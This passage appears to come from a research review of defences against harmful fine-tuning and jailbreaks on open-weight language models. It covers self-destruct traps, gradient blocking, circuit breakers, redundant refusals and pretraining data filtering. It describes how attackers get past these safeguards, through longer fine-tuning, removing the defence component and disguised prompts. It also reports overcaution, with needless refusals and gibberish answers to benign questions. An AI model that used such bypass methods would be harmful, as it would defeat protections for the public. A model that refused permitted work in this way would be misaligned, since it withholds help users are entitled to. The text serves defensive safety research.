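The expression in the second pair of brackets gives the weights after one simulated step of harmful training, where α is the size of the step. The collapse loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to one fixed word, "error", at every position in ordinary dialogue. If the simulated model gives "error" a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.1; if the probability is 0.001, the loss is about 6.9. The training is meant to produce a model that works normally but that one step of harmful training would turn into a model that can only repeat "error".

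On Gemma-2-9B, harmful fine-tuning had the following effect. The scores are the percentage of exchanges that a classifier judged harmful.

| Harmful training examples | Ordinary alignment | CTRAP |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.1% | 2.7% |
| 200 | 22.6% | 2.5% |
| 300 | 43.8% | 2.5% |
| 400 | 58.2% | 7.2% |
| 500 | 65.5% | 11.3% |

CTRAP lowered harmfulness from 25.1% to 4.0%, averaged over three models and over attacks with purely harmful and with mixed data. The best competing method lowered it to 17.5%. The alignment stage took 2.8 times as long.

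The last two rows of the table are a reason for caution, because harmfulness was still rising when the experiment stopped at 500 examples. The result also depends on careful settings. In one test, harmfulness was 2.2% with the default step size and 12.2% with a step a tenth as large. The evidence for the mechanism is less clear than the evidence for its effect. Yi and colleagues report that the collapse loss rises when the trap is triggered, but by their formula this loss should fall as a model collapses. They do show an attacked model answering with an endless string of "error", which is the intended behaviour.

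### Seventy-two longer attacks

Zloczower and colleagues then tested whether such defences survive an attacker who simply keeps going. They chose six: CTRAP, SDD and four anchoring methods.

- **Vaccine** disturbs the model's internal activity during safety training so that refusals survive small shifts.
- **VAA** disturbs the weights and gives extra attention to safety examples the model handles worst.
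- **SAM-unlearning** trains unlearning to survive small changes to the weights.
- **Booster** penalises any fall in harmful loss after one simulated harmful step.

The researchers built all six defences on Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Zephyr-7B, and attacked each defended model at three learning rates, for a total of 72 runs. Each attack trained the model on the same 9,000 harmful examples for three passes, or 3,375 steps. At 21 points during each run, they measured how useful the model's answers to harmful requests were, on a scale from 0 to 1, and its accuracy on 600 general questions. They ran the same attacks on undefended models for comparison.

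All 72 defended models ended more harmful than they were at release, by an average of 0.372. Most began to change within the first pass through the data, as the undefended models did. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the choice of defence made practically no difference after three passes. The six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended model finished at 0.528.

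Even a small rise counts as "more harmful than at release", and the smallest of the 72 rises was only 0.022. A few individual runs, all at the highest learning rate, show how much the outcomes varied.

| Defence and model | Harmfulness | General capability |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine, Llama-2 | 0.013 → 0.393 | 0.451 → 0.537 |
| CTRAP, Zephyr | 0.028 → 0.521 | 0.574 → 0.501 |
| VAA, Qwen3 | Peaked at 0.363, ended at 0.241 | 0.455 → 0.255 |
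| VAA, Zephyr | Never above 0.069 | 0.425 → 0.378 |

The attack on Vaccine succeeded and left the attacker with a more capable model than the one the developer had released. With CTRAP, the attacked model lost about seven points of capability, far short of the collapse CTRAP's designers intended. The longest attack they had tested used 500 harmful examples at a learning rate of 0.00001, while this one used 18 times as many examples at ten times the learning rate.

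VAA is the exception, because on Qwen3 harmfulness rose but capability fell to roughly chance level. Ordinary models can also lose capability under rough training, as happened in the TamperBench stress tests, so a drop like this counts as a success for the defence only when the same attack leaves an undefended model's capability intact. On Zephyr, VAA kept harmfulness low at all three learning rates. This may be partly because the defended model was already weak before any attack, scoring 0.425 on general capability compared with 0.664 for the undefended Zephyr, and a weaker model also gives less useful answers to harmful requests.

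The test has limits. Each run used a single seed, and the researchers had also used the 600 general questions to choose settings for four of the defences. They had to adapt SAM-unlearning, which was designed to remove hazardous biology knowledge, to make a model refuse. The six defences tested did not include TAR or SEAM. SEAM's inventors report that longer training made a protected model collapse instead of becoming harmful, but this result comes from their own experiments. The harmfulness score is based on answers to dangerous requests, so it cannot distinguish a model that regained dangerous knowledge from one that merely stopped refusing.

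### Null-space resistance

*Gradient Immunity* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, August 2026) proposed blocking the harmful gradient altogether. The method inserts a small fixed component after the model's last main layer. Text passes forward through the component unchanged, but when the text resembles known harmful examples, the component stops the gradient from flowing back into the earlier layers, so they learn nothing from it.

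The component recognises harmful text by h, the activations that reach it. Before release, the developer collects h for a set of harmful examples and finds directions that those examples hardly use, known as their null space. A matrix W keeps only the part of h that lies in those directions. The component then computes the ratio

size of hW / size of h

and blocks the gradient if the ratio is at or below a threshold. For instance, if harmful examples use only the first of two directions, an activation of (3, 0) has a ratio of 0 and the component blocks it. An activation of (3, 4) has a ratio of 4/5 and gets through.

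In six combinations of model and dataset, harmful fine-tuning did not change the defended model's rate of harmful answers. On one dataset, the same training raised an undefended Llama model's rate from 1% to 74%. The defense's perfect result is less surprising given that its threshold was loose enough to block every harmful example the developer held, and the attacker's examples came from the same collection. The trainable layers therefore received no gradients to learn from.

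The method also assumes that the attacker cannot remove, replace or retrain the component. The defence depends heavily on this assumption, because anyone who downloads an ordinary open-weight model can edit any part of it. Huang and colleagues suggest fusing the component with neighbouring layers, but they describe their attempt as preliminary and exclude removal from their tests. They also limited the attack to about 100 harmful examples and the last five layers.

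Harmful text unlike the developer's examples could go unblocked and gradually shift the activations the component relies on. In a related experiment, researchers trained a protected Qwen model on harmless but unfamiliar data and kept the threshold fixed. At a low learning rate the component still blocked all the harmful examples, but at 0.0003 it blocked none. Covering more kinds of harm is also difficult, because a larger and more varied collection of examples leaves fewer unused directions. An exact null space existed for at most 91 examples, and in one setting for only 13. An approximate version handled several hundred, but with 500 it let through only a little over 60% of safe examples.

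### Gradient sealing

Gradient sealing closes pathways inside the network instead of protecting its output. Li, Wang and colleagues (September 2026), in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, use a property of the units in many current models. When a unit's input is strongly negative, small changes in that input hardly affect its output, so little gradient passes through it. A typical unit's slope is about 1.09 at an input of 2 and about −0.01 at an input of −6.

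The developer briefly fine-tunes a disposable copy of the model on forbidden text and notes which units receive higher inputs as the copy learns. The developer then trains those units in the original model to have strongly negative inputs on forbidden text. The same training suppresses forbidden answers and preserves ordinary ones.

The researchers tried to restore hazardous knowledge to Zephyr-7B by training it on documents the developer had not used. After 125 steps, the sealed model scored 34.1% on WMDP's biology questions and 30.2% on its cybersecurity questions, compared with 65.4% and 43.8% for the undefended model. But older unlearning methods did nearly as well, with RMU scoring 34.8% in biology and NPO scoring 31.1% in cybersecurity.

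RMU's good result suggests the attack was mild. In Rosati and colleagues' comparison, RMU failed much faster at a similar learning rate, though the model and training text were different. Li and colleagues used one learning rate on WMDP and stopped after 150 steps, so their results do not show what happens to a sealed model under the long attacks that gradually weakened other defences.

They also tested whether sealing could stop a model from learning facts it had never known, using facts about invented authors. On the largest model, Qwen3.5-9B, sealing failed when the attacker's facts differed from the developer's. After five passes through the data, the sealed model scored 92.9% for reproducing the forbidden answers, slightly above the undefended model's 90.9%. When both sides used the same facts, sealing held the score to 45.1%, so its success depended largely on the developer knowing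 the attacker's data in advance.

The "sealing" inside the network is only partial. In a smaller Qwen model, the average slope of the chosen units fell by about 23% on the attacker's text and 11% on ordinary text, so most of the gradient could still get through. The model could also still learn from harmless data, which is harder to guarantee with a tighter seal.

### What legitimate users pay

Any capability lost to a defence is lost for everyone who uses the model, whether or not anybody attacks it. This loss was largest for VAA on Zephyr, the most durable result in the 72 runs. Before any attack, the defended model was already about 24 points below the original in general capability, and the attack at the highest learning rate lowered it by fewer than five more.

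SEAM reduced general ability less on most models, by 0.8 points on Llama-2 and 2.6 on the larger Qwen model, but by 6.3 on the 8-billion-parameter Llama. Users could still train the defended Llama-2 for their own purposes. Its accuracy after fine-tuning rose slightly on film reviews and fell from 18.8% to 17.3% on mathematics. CTRAP did about as well, with average accuracy on three harmless tasks within a point of ordinary alignment.

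A defence that responds to harmful training might also interfere with harmless fine-tuning. The SEAM paper tested this by fine-tuning the defended model on 2,000 prompts that sound sensitive but are harmless. General ability rose slightly, and wrongful refusals fell from 16% to 8%. When a fifth of the training data was harmful, the defended model kept its general ability, and its harmfulness reached only 9.5%, compared with 76.6% without the defence.

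Null-space resistance is more likely to interfere with ordinary fine-tuning. On the hardest of its three datasets, it blocked 21% of safe examples in the Qwen model and 31% in the Llama model. A company that fine-tuned such a model on medical or legal questions might find that the model had learned nothing from many of them, with no error message to explain why.

These checks all used harmless data or treated harmful data as an attack. Some people have good reasons to train on harmful text, such as a team that needs realistic examples of hate speech to build a filter for it. Their gradients could look much like an attacker's, and none of these defences can detect the user's intent. A developer could offer such users an unprotected copy of the model, but would then have to keep that copy from leaking.

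### The attacker moves second

An attacker can study the published weights before choosing the data, the optimizer, the learning rate and the length of training. Training the defence for longer does not remove this advantage, because the attacker can always respond with more training. Zloczower and colleagues cite older advice from research on attacks against image classifiers that few realistic attackers can run 100 steps but not 1,000. They recommend plotting harmfulness and capability throughout an attack, alongside those of an undefended model under the same attack, instead of reporting results at a single stopping point.

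Self-destruction does not prevent repeated attempts, even when the damage is hard to repair. In the SEAM experiments, retraining a collapsed model on 10,000 examples for 50 passes restored its general ability to only 25.8%, about half its original level. But an attacker can start again from the original file, losing only the computing time used in the failed attempt. The defense therefore has to work for every setting the attacker might try, including gentle ones that take longer.

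Henderson and colleagues point out that restricting access to a model loses its value once an equally capable model is freely available. The same problem applies to their own proposal. If one developer publishes a model that resists harmful retraining and another publishes an undefended model of similar ability, an attacker will download the undefended one.

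## Experiments that make models stop or break down on hostile and unfamiliar inputs

Inputs alone can put a model under pressure while its weights stay fixed. Most attackers can only send it text, and unfamiliar situations can cause trouble without any attacker. Researchers have trained some models to produce nonsense when they would otherwise comply with a harmful request, and others to keep refusing after an attack has disabled part of what makes them refuse. Both designs sharply reduced harmful answers in most tests, but also somewhat impaired harmless ones. For situations that are unfamiliar but not hostile, experimenters have mostly tried making the whole system stop or ask for help.

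### How circuit breakers work

A successful jailbreak often makes a model less accurate (the jailbreak tax), but nothing in ordinary models concentrates that loss on dangerous answers. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) tried to concentrate it there by training models to break down when the internal activity that produces harmful answers appears. They reasoned that this activity is much the same however an attacker disguises the request.

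The training uses harmful text and harmless text. Llama-3 already refused most harmful requests, which would have kept it from reaching the internal states the researchers wanted to disrupt, so they removed the requests and trained on the harmful answers alone. The harmless text included ordinary conversations, innocent questions that sound dangerous and, for Llama-3, examples of proper refusals. The loss is

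a × max(0, cosine of old and new activity on harmful text) + b × distance between old and new activity on harmless text

where "old" refers to the original model and "new" to the model in training. At first all the weight is on a, and by the end a and b are equal.

Suppose a harmful sentence produced the activity (3, 4) in the original model. If it now produces (4, 3), the cosine between the two is 0.96, and training keeps pushing the new activity away from the original. Once the activity reaches (4, −3), the cosine is zero and training stops changing it. The later layers learned to work with (3, 4), so they can make little use of activity at right angles to it. When Zou and colleagues instead tried the fixed random target from the unlearning method RMU, training failed to converge.

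When the finished model was given the opening of a harmful answer, its internal activity changed sharply from the tenth layer onwards, before it had written a word of its own. A developer could monitor for this change and replace the model's nonsense output with a clear message telling the user that the model had failed.

On Llama-3-8B, the share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 38.1% to 3.8%, averaged over plain requests and nine kinds of attack. On Mistral-7B, it fell from 76.7% to 9.8%. General test scores dropped by less than 1%, and needless refusals in a sample of real conversations rose from 2.2% to 6.2% for Llama-3. A version that could operate software tools complied with harmful requests over 80% less often than the original, even when testers forced it to begin with a tool call.

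Zou and colleagues limited their claims to single exchanges and to content that a model should not produce for anyone. Protection was strongest against the kinds of harm that the training text covered. Training on a broad category such as illegal activities protected against more kinds of harm than training on cybercrime did.

### What later evaluations found

Several groups have since tested circuit breakers while presenting their own defences, so they had some interest in finding weaknesses. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *X-Boundary*, studied attacks that build towards a harmful request over several turns of conversation. They retrained circuit breakers on such conversations and compared them with X-Boundary, which adds a loss that separates the model's internal activity for refusals from its activity for harmless questions on sensitive subjects. The table gives results for one of their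 three attacks.

| Model | Defence | Successful attacks | Needless refusals | Mathematics score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | None | 58.5% | 8.0% | 79.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | Circuit breakers | 16.5% | 36.0% | 78.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | X-Boundary | 16.5% | 8.0% | 78.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 76.0% | 1.7% | 80.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Circuit breakers | 15.5% | 34.0% | 80.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | X-Boundary | 17.5% | 5.3% | 80.5% |
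| Mistral-7B | None | 70.0% | 4.3% | 45.3% |
| Mistral-7B | Circuit breakers | 15.0% | 55.0% | 46.6% |
| Mistral-7B | X-Boundary | 16.0% | 10.3% | 45.3% |

Circuit breakers worked against these longer attacks and barely affected the models' mathematics performance, but the models began refusing many harmless questions. Lu and colleagues attribute this to an imprecise boundary between harmful and harmless requests. A question about how methamphetamine harms the body produces internal activity close to that of a harmful request, so training that disrupts one easily disrupts the other. X-Boundary avoided most of these needless refusals on the test in the table, but on another test it still raised Llama-3's rate of needless refusals from 13.7% to 28.7%.

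Whether an attack on a circuit-broken model counts as a success can depend on the judge. In *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*, Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) tested the published circuit-broken Llama-3 with an attack that requires access to the model's internals. They made six attempts at each of 41 harmful requests and kept the most harmful result. One automated judge counted 90% of the requests as successes and another counted 29%. Simko and colleagues think the first judge relies too heavily on an answer's opening words. The designers of circuit breakers intended answers that start compliant to dissolve into nonsense, so the lower figure is probably the better guide to harm. It is still about three times the worst result Zou and colleagues reported for this model.

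Simko and colleagues also rewrote harmful requests with random capital letters and translated them into five languages. For the worst version of each request, circuit breakers shifted the model's internal activity on average only about half or two-thirds as far as for the original wording, depending on the distance measure. The defence therefore weakens as harmful text looks less like the training examples.

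The benefit also varies between models. In *JPU*, Wang, Jian and colleagues (2026) assembled 70,000 hostile prompts using six methods. Circuit breakers reduced the prompts' success rate from 21.2% to 11.2% on Llama-2, but only from 16.4% to 14.8% on Llama-3.

The most damaging finding is that circuit breaking can make a model answer harmless questions with gibberish. Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026), in *AnchorRep*, tried 2,000 attack prompts, most of them developed against other models. None succeeded on the circuit-broken Llama-3, and about 1% did on Mistral. They then asked 1,320 harmless questions that sound dangerous. Llama-3 answered 77.1% of them with gibberish, and Mistral 22.1%.

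Standard measures would not have shown this. Llama-3's needless refusals on the same questions fell by 48.6 percentage points, presumably because gibberish does not count as a refusal. An evaluator who counted only refusals would have concluded that the model had become more helpful. Its MMLU score fell by just 1.6 points. The damage seems to affect mainly harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, the kind that doctors, virologists and security testers ask.

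### Fluent answers with nothing in them

Wertheizer and colleagues propose a different way to disrupt harmful answers, which pushes a model's internal activity on harmful prompts away from that of a second, unchanged model, while other losses hold its behaviour on harmless prompts steady. On five models, at most 1.1% of the attacks developed against other models succeeded, and none of the answers to harmless questions were gibberish.

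When the defended models did not refuse, they often wrote fluent answers with no usable content, for example by describing a device that does not exist. Wertheizer and colleagues call this "hollow compliance" and interpret it to mean that the model can still write coherently but can no longer give harmful instructions that would work. If they are right, a dangerous capability failed before a useful one under pressure from a prompt.

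The evidence for this interpretation is thin because it comes from reading the answers. Distinguishing a lost ability from an unused one would require a test of hazardous knowledge with checkable answers. The low success rates also depend partly on the researchers' judgement, because they reclassified answers that an automated judge had flagged but in which they found nothing usable. One attack aimed directly at the defended Llama-3 still succeeded 42% of the time, compared with 50% on the undefended model.

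### Refusals with more than one support

Coalson and Hong want a model under attack to keep refusing without breaking down. Refusal depends on a single direction in the model's internal activity, roughly the average difference between its activity on harmful and harmless prompts. If the model loses this direction, it complies with harmful requests. Six quite different kinds of jailbreak all weakened it, in one case by 83%.

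Coalson and Hong therefore train the model to refuse without it:

1. They find a direction that controls refusal in the current model.
2. They remove this direction, and every direction found in earlier rounds, from the model's activity on harmful prompts.
3. They train the model to refuse those prompts anyway, while keeping its answers to harmless prompts close to the original model's.
4. They repeat the process for ten rounds and keep the version that resists attacks best on a separate set of prompts.

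If the columns of a matrix Q are perpendicular directions of length one that span everything found so far, the removal step replaces the activity h with

h − Q × Qᵀ × h

Suppose the first two rounds found the first two of three directions. An activity of (5, 2, 3) then becomes (0, 0, 3), and the model can refuse only by using the third direction.

The table shows results for the five main models. Attack success is an average over six kinds of jailbreak. The next column gives the share of 50 harmless but dangerous-sounding questions that each model answered. An AI judge rated conversation out of 10.

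| Model | Successful attacks | Harmless questions answered | Conversation rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 14.2% → 1.0% | 72% → 46% | 6.0 → 5.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | 10.9% → 0.5% | 98% → 92% | 6.4 → 6.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 40.9% → 1.1% | 98% → 88% | 6.8 → 6.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 47.5% → 4.6% | 100% → 76% | 6.8 → 6.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 28.5% → 1.1% | 94% → 96% | 7.0 → 7.1 |

Across the five models, 1.6% of attacks succeeded. The best of four rival defences allowed 2.1%. That difference could be due to chance, but that defence also refused more harmless prompts.

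Coalson and Hong report that their models answered 88.5% of harmless prompts. That figure averages the results for everyday instructions, where the models answered about 97%, and for the dangerous-sounding questions in the table, where the average fell from 92% to 80%. The 80% figure matters more to someone working in a sensitive field, and it may be too high because the training data included 200 other questions from the same collection.

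The extra computation is modest. Each update takes about two forward and two backward passes through the network, compared with one of each for ordinary fine-tuning and eleven of each for two of the competing defences. Each round uses only about 10,000 examples, and Coalson and Hong estimate that simple changes could cut the total computation by a factor of eight. Training only small added matrices worked about as well as training every weight, and the two models used in this comparison answered more harmless prompts when trained this way.

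### How independent the supports are

Redundancy helps only if the parts fail separately. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* illustrates this with ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If their failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If their failures are perfectly correlated, all ten fail together 10% of the time, so nine of them add no protection.

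Refusal directions inside one network fall somewhere between these extremes. In the trained Llama-3, removing all ten directions raised the success rate of harmful requests only from 0% to 1%. The same test raised it to 97% in a comparison model whose training had removed only the latest direction in each round. But only the first five directions were noticeably active on harmful prompts, and each jailbreak the researchers examined weakened all five to some degree. Removing a new refusal direction found in the finished Llama-3 let 17% of harmful requests through, compared with 93% for the original model, so a single direction still matters.

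Other weaknesses depend on the model and the attack. One jailbreak succeeded 21.5% of the time on Gemma-2-9B. The trained Llama-3 failed more than 80% of the time against an attacker with more control over the output than an ordinary user has. After thousands of attempts at each request, attackers succeeded on 14% of requests to Llama-2, down from 98%, and 12% of requests to the smaller Gemma model, down from 82%. Coalson and Hong did not test models trained to reason at length before answering and caution that refusal may work differently in those models.

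One of their tests directly measures whether safety or general ability fails first. They disabled more and more of the neurons that seemed to matter for safety but not for ordinary work, and tracked both harmful compliance and general accuracy. Three of four original models complied with at least 85% of harmful requests before they had lost 8% of their accuracy. After fail-closed training, the models had to lose about 19% of their accuracy before compliance passed the same level. The training makes the safeguard last longer relative to the capability it guards, so someone who breaks the safeguard this way ends up with a worse model, though the training does not remove any dangerous knowledge.

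### Agents that ask for help

An agent whose surroundings have changed has to notice that something is unfamiliar and then act cautiously. Circuit breakers and redundant refusals would help little here, because nothing in the agent's input looks harmful.

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Danesh and colleagues (2024) let agents in the game CoinRun ask a supervisor for help, and compared several rules for deciding when to ask. Langosco and colleagues had found that agents in this game ran to the end of the level and ignored a coin that had moved. The supervisor was another agent that had trained on levels with the coin in its new positions.

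Asking for help consistently improved performance, but rules based on the agent's internal state prompted it to ask only after it had made a mistake. Trinh and colleagues investigated why and found signs that the internal state did not represent the coin at all. The agents had not needed to track the coin to earn their reward in training, so their internal state did not look unusual when the coin was in a strange place.

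The wider project added a maze game, where sophisticated detectors of unfamiliar situations also did poorly. They were less effective than a simple rule of asking for help after spending a long time on a level without finishing it. This rule works in a game where failure is slow and harmless, but it would not help the hospital's purchasing agent, whose first order of counterfeit drugs might go through without delay.

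Mathematical work is more encouraging, though it relies on idealised assumptions. Benjamin Plaut, Hanlin Zhu and Stuart Russell designed a learning algorithm that asks a mentor for help to avoid irreversible mistakes. They proved that, over time, its performance approaches the mentor's and the rate at which it asks for help falls towards zero. Sarah Liaw and Plaut replaced the mentor with a safe fallback action, such as doing nothing, and proved a similar result under stronger assumptions.

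Even an instruction can make language model agents safer. Vamshi Krishna Bonagiri and others told agents that they could quit a task, and should do so if they could not rule out bad consequences. Without this instruction, the agents tended to carry on despite signs of danger. Adding it raised their safety ratings by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 3 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03.

### Stopping everything or losing only the dangerous skills

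An agent that stops entirely in unfamiliar situations has to detect that a situation is unfamiliar, and the CoinRun results show that it can easily miss a change that matters. Disabling only a model's dangerous skills, by making it break down on harmful material, requires the model to recognise harm instead. This can also easily go wrong, as the gibberish in Llama-3's answers shows.

A system can also stop when it detects harm. Zou and colleagues trained a small classifier to read the model's internal activity and replace the rest of the answer with a refusal message as soon as it flagged a word. On Llama-3, harmful requests succeeded 32.6% of the time without protection, 6.8% with the classifier and 3.1% with circuit breakers, at the same rate of needless refusals. With the classifier, the user gets a clear message instead of nonsense. The comparison is biased in the classifier's favour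 because the attackers did not know it was there. Like other added filters, it would offer little protection for an open-weight model.

When nobody can take over from an AI system that stops, it would be better for the system to lose only its dangerous skills than to stop entirely. A clinic's AI medical assistant that encountered an unfamiliar disease could lose its ability to help engineer pathogens and still help with the problems it could handle.

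There is very little evidence that developers can produce this kind of selective loss under natural distribution shift. The experiments on circuit breakers and fail-closed training used deliberate attacks, openly harmful requests, or harmless questions chosen to resemble them. The nearest evidence is discouraging, because circuit breakers had less effect when harmful requests were in unusual formats or concerned kinds of harm that the training had not covered. Hadeliya and colleagues compared harmful and harmless tasks as inputs grew longer, but only in models without these defences. Nobody appears to have tracked both the hazardous and the harmless skills of a defended model as ordinary inputs became less familiar.

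## Experiments that separate dangerous knowledge during pretraining

Unlearning, self-destruction and circuit breakers all act on a model that already has dangerous knowledge. A developer who trains a model from scratch can act earlier. They can delete dangerous text from the pretraining data, or confine what the model learns from that text to a small group of weights and remove those weights before release. In most experiments, both approaches made the knowledge slower to restore than unlearning did, but restoring it was still cheap in the two cases where anyone has estimated the price.

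Unlearning tends to leave traces of a fact in the weights, and retraining can quickly recover the fact from them. A model that never learned the fact has no such traces, so an attacker must find text that teaches it and train the model until it learns. This advantage is only partial, because a model that has read nothing about pathogen engineering has still read a great deal about cells, proteins and laboratory work, which makes the missing subject easier to learn.

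### Filtering hazardous biology out of the data

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried deletion on language models with 6.9 billion parameters. Their filter works in two stages:

1. An AI model lists key terms from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology, and a simple program searches all the training data for them. About 92% of the documents in the main phase of training contain too few of these terms to need another look.
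2. A small classifier reads the remaining documents and removes those it rates as hazardous.

Running the filter took less than 1% of the computation used for training. The researchers trained one model on unfiltered data and others on filtered data, each on 550 billion tokens. Their strong filter removed every document that the word search had flagged, about 8% of the total, without using the classifier. A weaker version used the classifier in the short final phase of training, where it removed 5% of documents, compared with 9% for the strong filter. The researchers deliberately made both versions remove too much, because a missed document could teach the model something dangerous.

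O'Brien and colleagues also found that always picking the longest answer gives a score of 46% on the biology part of WMDP, the usual test, so a score in the forties doesn't prove knowledge. They therefore removed the questions that other models could guess from the answer options alone, which left 868. In a second version, with 1,076 questions, the model had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives.

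The filtered models scored at chance on the second version, and their general abilities outside biology showed no clear damage. Circuit breakers applied to the unfiltered model did slightly better than filtering on the multiple-choice version and slightly worse on the other. Before any retraining, filtering worked about as well as the best methods that developers can apply after pretraining.

### Resistance to retraining

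O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on hazardous biology papers for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as the models with circuit breakers. Harmless fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text left the filtered models' scores on hazardous knowledge unchanged, whereas the circuit breakers quickly stopped working. A company that adapts a filtered model for tutoring is therefore unlikely to restore its hazardous knowledge by accident.

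Adding circuit breakers to a filtered model made it more resistant to prompts that contained sample questions with answers, and to attacks on its internal activity. The addition may also have slightly improved resistance to fine-tuning.

Teaching the model falsehoods about biological threats did not help. The researchers had another AI model rewrite the hazardous papers with false content, then added the rewritten papers to the final phase of training. They expected this to make the true facts harder to learn, but the model's scores on tests of hazardous knowledge often rose. They suspect that the false papers made the model familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

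Filtering also seems to work for knowledge but not for behaviour. Other groups have removed toxic text from pretraining data, and their models were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model needs precise facts to explain a laboratory technique, and that few documents contain them. Being rude or agreeing to a harmful request requires no special knowledge, so a model can learn these behaviours from almost any part of its training data.

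### What it costs to undo a filter

O'Brien and colleagues concede that ten thousand steps is not much computation. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of one such attack at under $100 of computing time, assuming the attacker already has suitable text.

That assumption matters because good text may be the expensive part of an attack. WMDP and its training documents cost over $200,000 to produce, and genuinely dangerous material would probably be harder to collect. Nobody has measured how much less effective an attack is with worse text, so this protection is plausible but its size is unknown.

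Maiwald and colleagues removed viral proteins from the training data of models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. This made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but barely changed their performance on other proteins. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the filtered models improved only 36% as much as unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but 99% as much for other proteins. However, filtering leaves little protection when the removed data is public.

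Before any retraining, the models fail in the order a developer would want. But fine-tuning on the missing viral proteins restored the lost performance for less than $80, even in the largest model, and sacrificed little general ability. In a 650-million-parameter model, it closed a gap of about 0.4 in the loss on viral proteins and raised the loss on other proteins by less than 0.03.

Researchers also dispute whether missing knowledge explains the resistance of the *Deep Ignorance* models. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) made an adjustment to the filtered model that took little compute and left its answers the same but changed how it responded to training. After 293 training steps, the adjusted model scored 69.3% on its training questions, level with the unadjusted, unfiltered model's 68.9%. On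 new questions it scored 54.0%, compared with 60.0% for the unfiltered model and 45.3% for the unadjusted filtered model. A similar adjustment made the unfiltered model learn more slowly than the filtered one.

The paper also proves that a lack of information doesn't guarantee slow learning, by constructing a simple model that reveals nothing about the right answers and still learns them in one step. This is a good reason not to assume that a model will learn material slowly just because it never saw it in training. The experiment is weaker evidence that filtering adds little or nothing, because it used three short runs per setting and the remaining gap on new questions is within the variation between runs. It does mean that future tests should try such adjustments on both models before crediting the filter.

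### Removing words instead of documents

A document filter has to keep or discard a whole text, but dangerous passages often occur inside harmless documents. OpenAI's early model GPT-2 picked up some basic French from English pages that quoted French phrases. Rathi and Radford (2026) therefore filtered individual tokens in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. If an article on water-saving farms mentions salmonella once, their method can remove the mention and keep the rest of the article.

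These experiments used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and biology as the neighbouring subject to protect. A small classifier marks the medical tokens, which the developer can then either mask or remove. With loss masking, the model reads a medical word but isn't trained to predict it. Removal also replaces the word with a placeholder, so the model never sees it, but some sentences stop making sense.

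In models with 521 million parameters, token filtering reduced the ability to predict medical text as much as document filtering did, with less harm to biology. In the largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, scores on two medical exams fell to around chance. Performance fell slightly in biology and not at all in other subjects.

The effect grew with scale. The largest model with medical tokens removed predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one 7,000th of the computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about one 30th. These figures measure how little medicine the models had learned by the end of pretraining. The models' advantage in resisting retraining was much smaller. To match the unfiltered model on medical text, the token-removal model needed 13 times as much fine-tuning data as a model treated with the unlearning method RMU, and the document-filtered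 model needed 1.5 times as much.

Rathi and Radford found that a model could still learn to refuse medical questions after token removal, even though a model that knows nothing about a subject might be unable to recognise it. After the same refusal training, the token-removal model declined medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model and did not refuse noticeably more everyday requests. The document-filtered model refused everyday requests almost as often as medical ones. The token-removal model may have learned only to separate familiar words from unfamiliar ones. That is enough for refusing a whole subject, but filtered models were poor at telling neurology from infectious disease, so a developer could not easily set different rules for each.

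### Training against the deleted text

The text that a filter removes can also be used in training, as an example of what the model should not learn. After every 50 ordinary training steps, Glarou and Jaggi added one step of gradient ascent, which made the model worse at predicting the most clearly medical documents. Gradient ascent tends to severely damage a finished model, but here the ordinary steps in between kept repairing the damage to the model's general abilities.

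The table shows how many millions of tokens of medical text each model needed before it predicted medical papers as well as an unfiltered model. The RMU model was also trained with document filtering.

| Method | 113 million parameters | 224 million | 521 million | 1.03 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
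| Token filtering | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Document filtering with suppression | 0.39 | 0.47 | 1.58 | 2.09 |

Suppression is the only method in the table whose resistance rose steeply with model size. At the largest size, it damaged biology performance far less than RMU, though somewhat more than filtering alone. But even two million tokens is only 0.01% of the model's pretraining data. On medical exam questions, the suppressed model had also lost its lead over the token-filtered one by the end of the longest attacks.

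### How selective gradient masking works

Every filter depends on labels, which are expensive and often wrong. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that when the *Deep Ignorance* classifier catches 98% of hazardous documents, only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous. A higher threshold for flagging would keep more harmless text but also let more dangerous text through.

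Shilov and colleagues developed selective gradient masking to cope with such mistakes. It builds on gradient routing, an earlier technique that controls which weights learn from which data:

1. Before training, the developer sets aside a small part of every layer for the dangerous subject.
2. When the model trains on text labelled as dangerous, the whole network makes the prediction, but the developer sets the gradient to zero for every weight outside the designated part. Only the designated weights learn from the text.
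3. When it trains on text labelled as harmless, the developer switches the designated part off, so the rest of the network learns to work without it.
4. When it trains on unlabelled text, the whole network is active and every weight can change.
5. After training, the developer sets the designated weights to zero.

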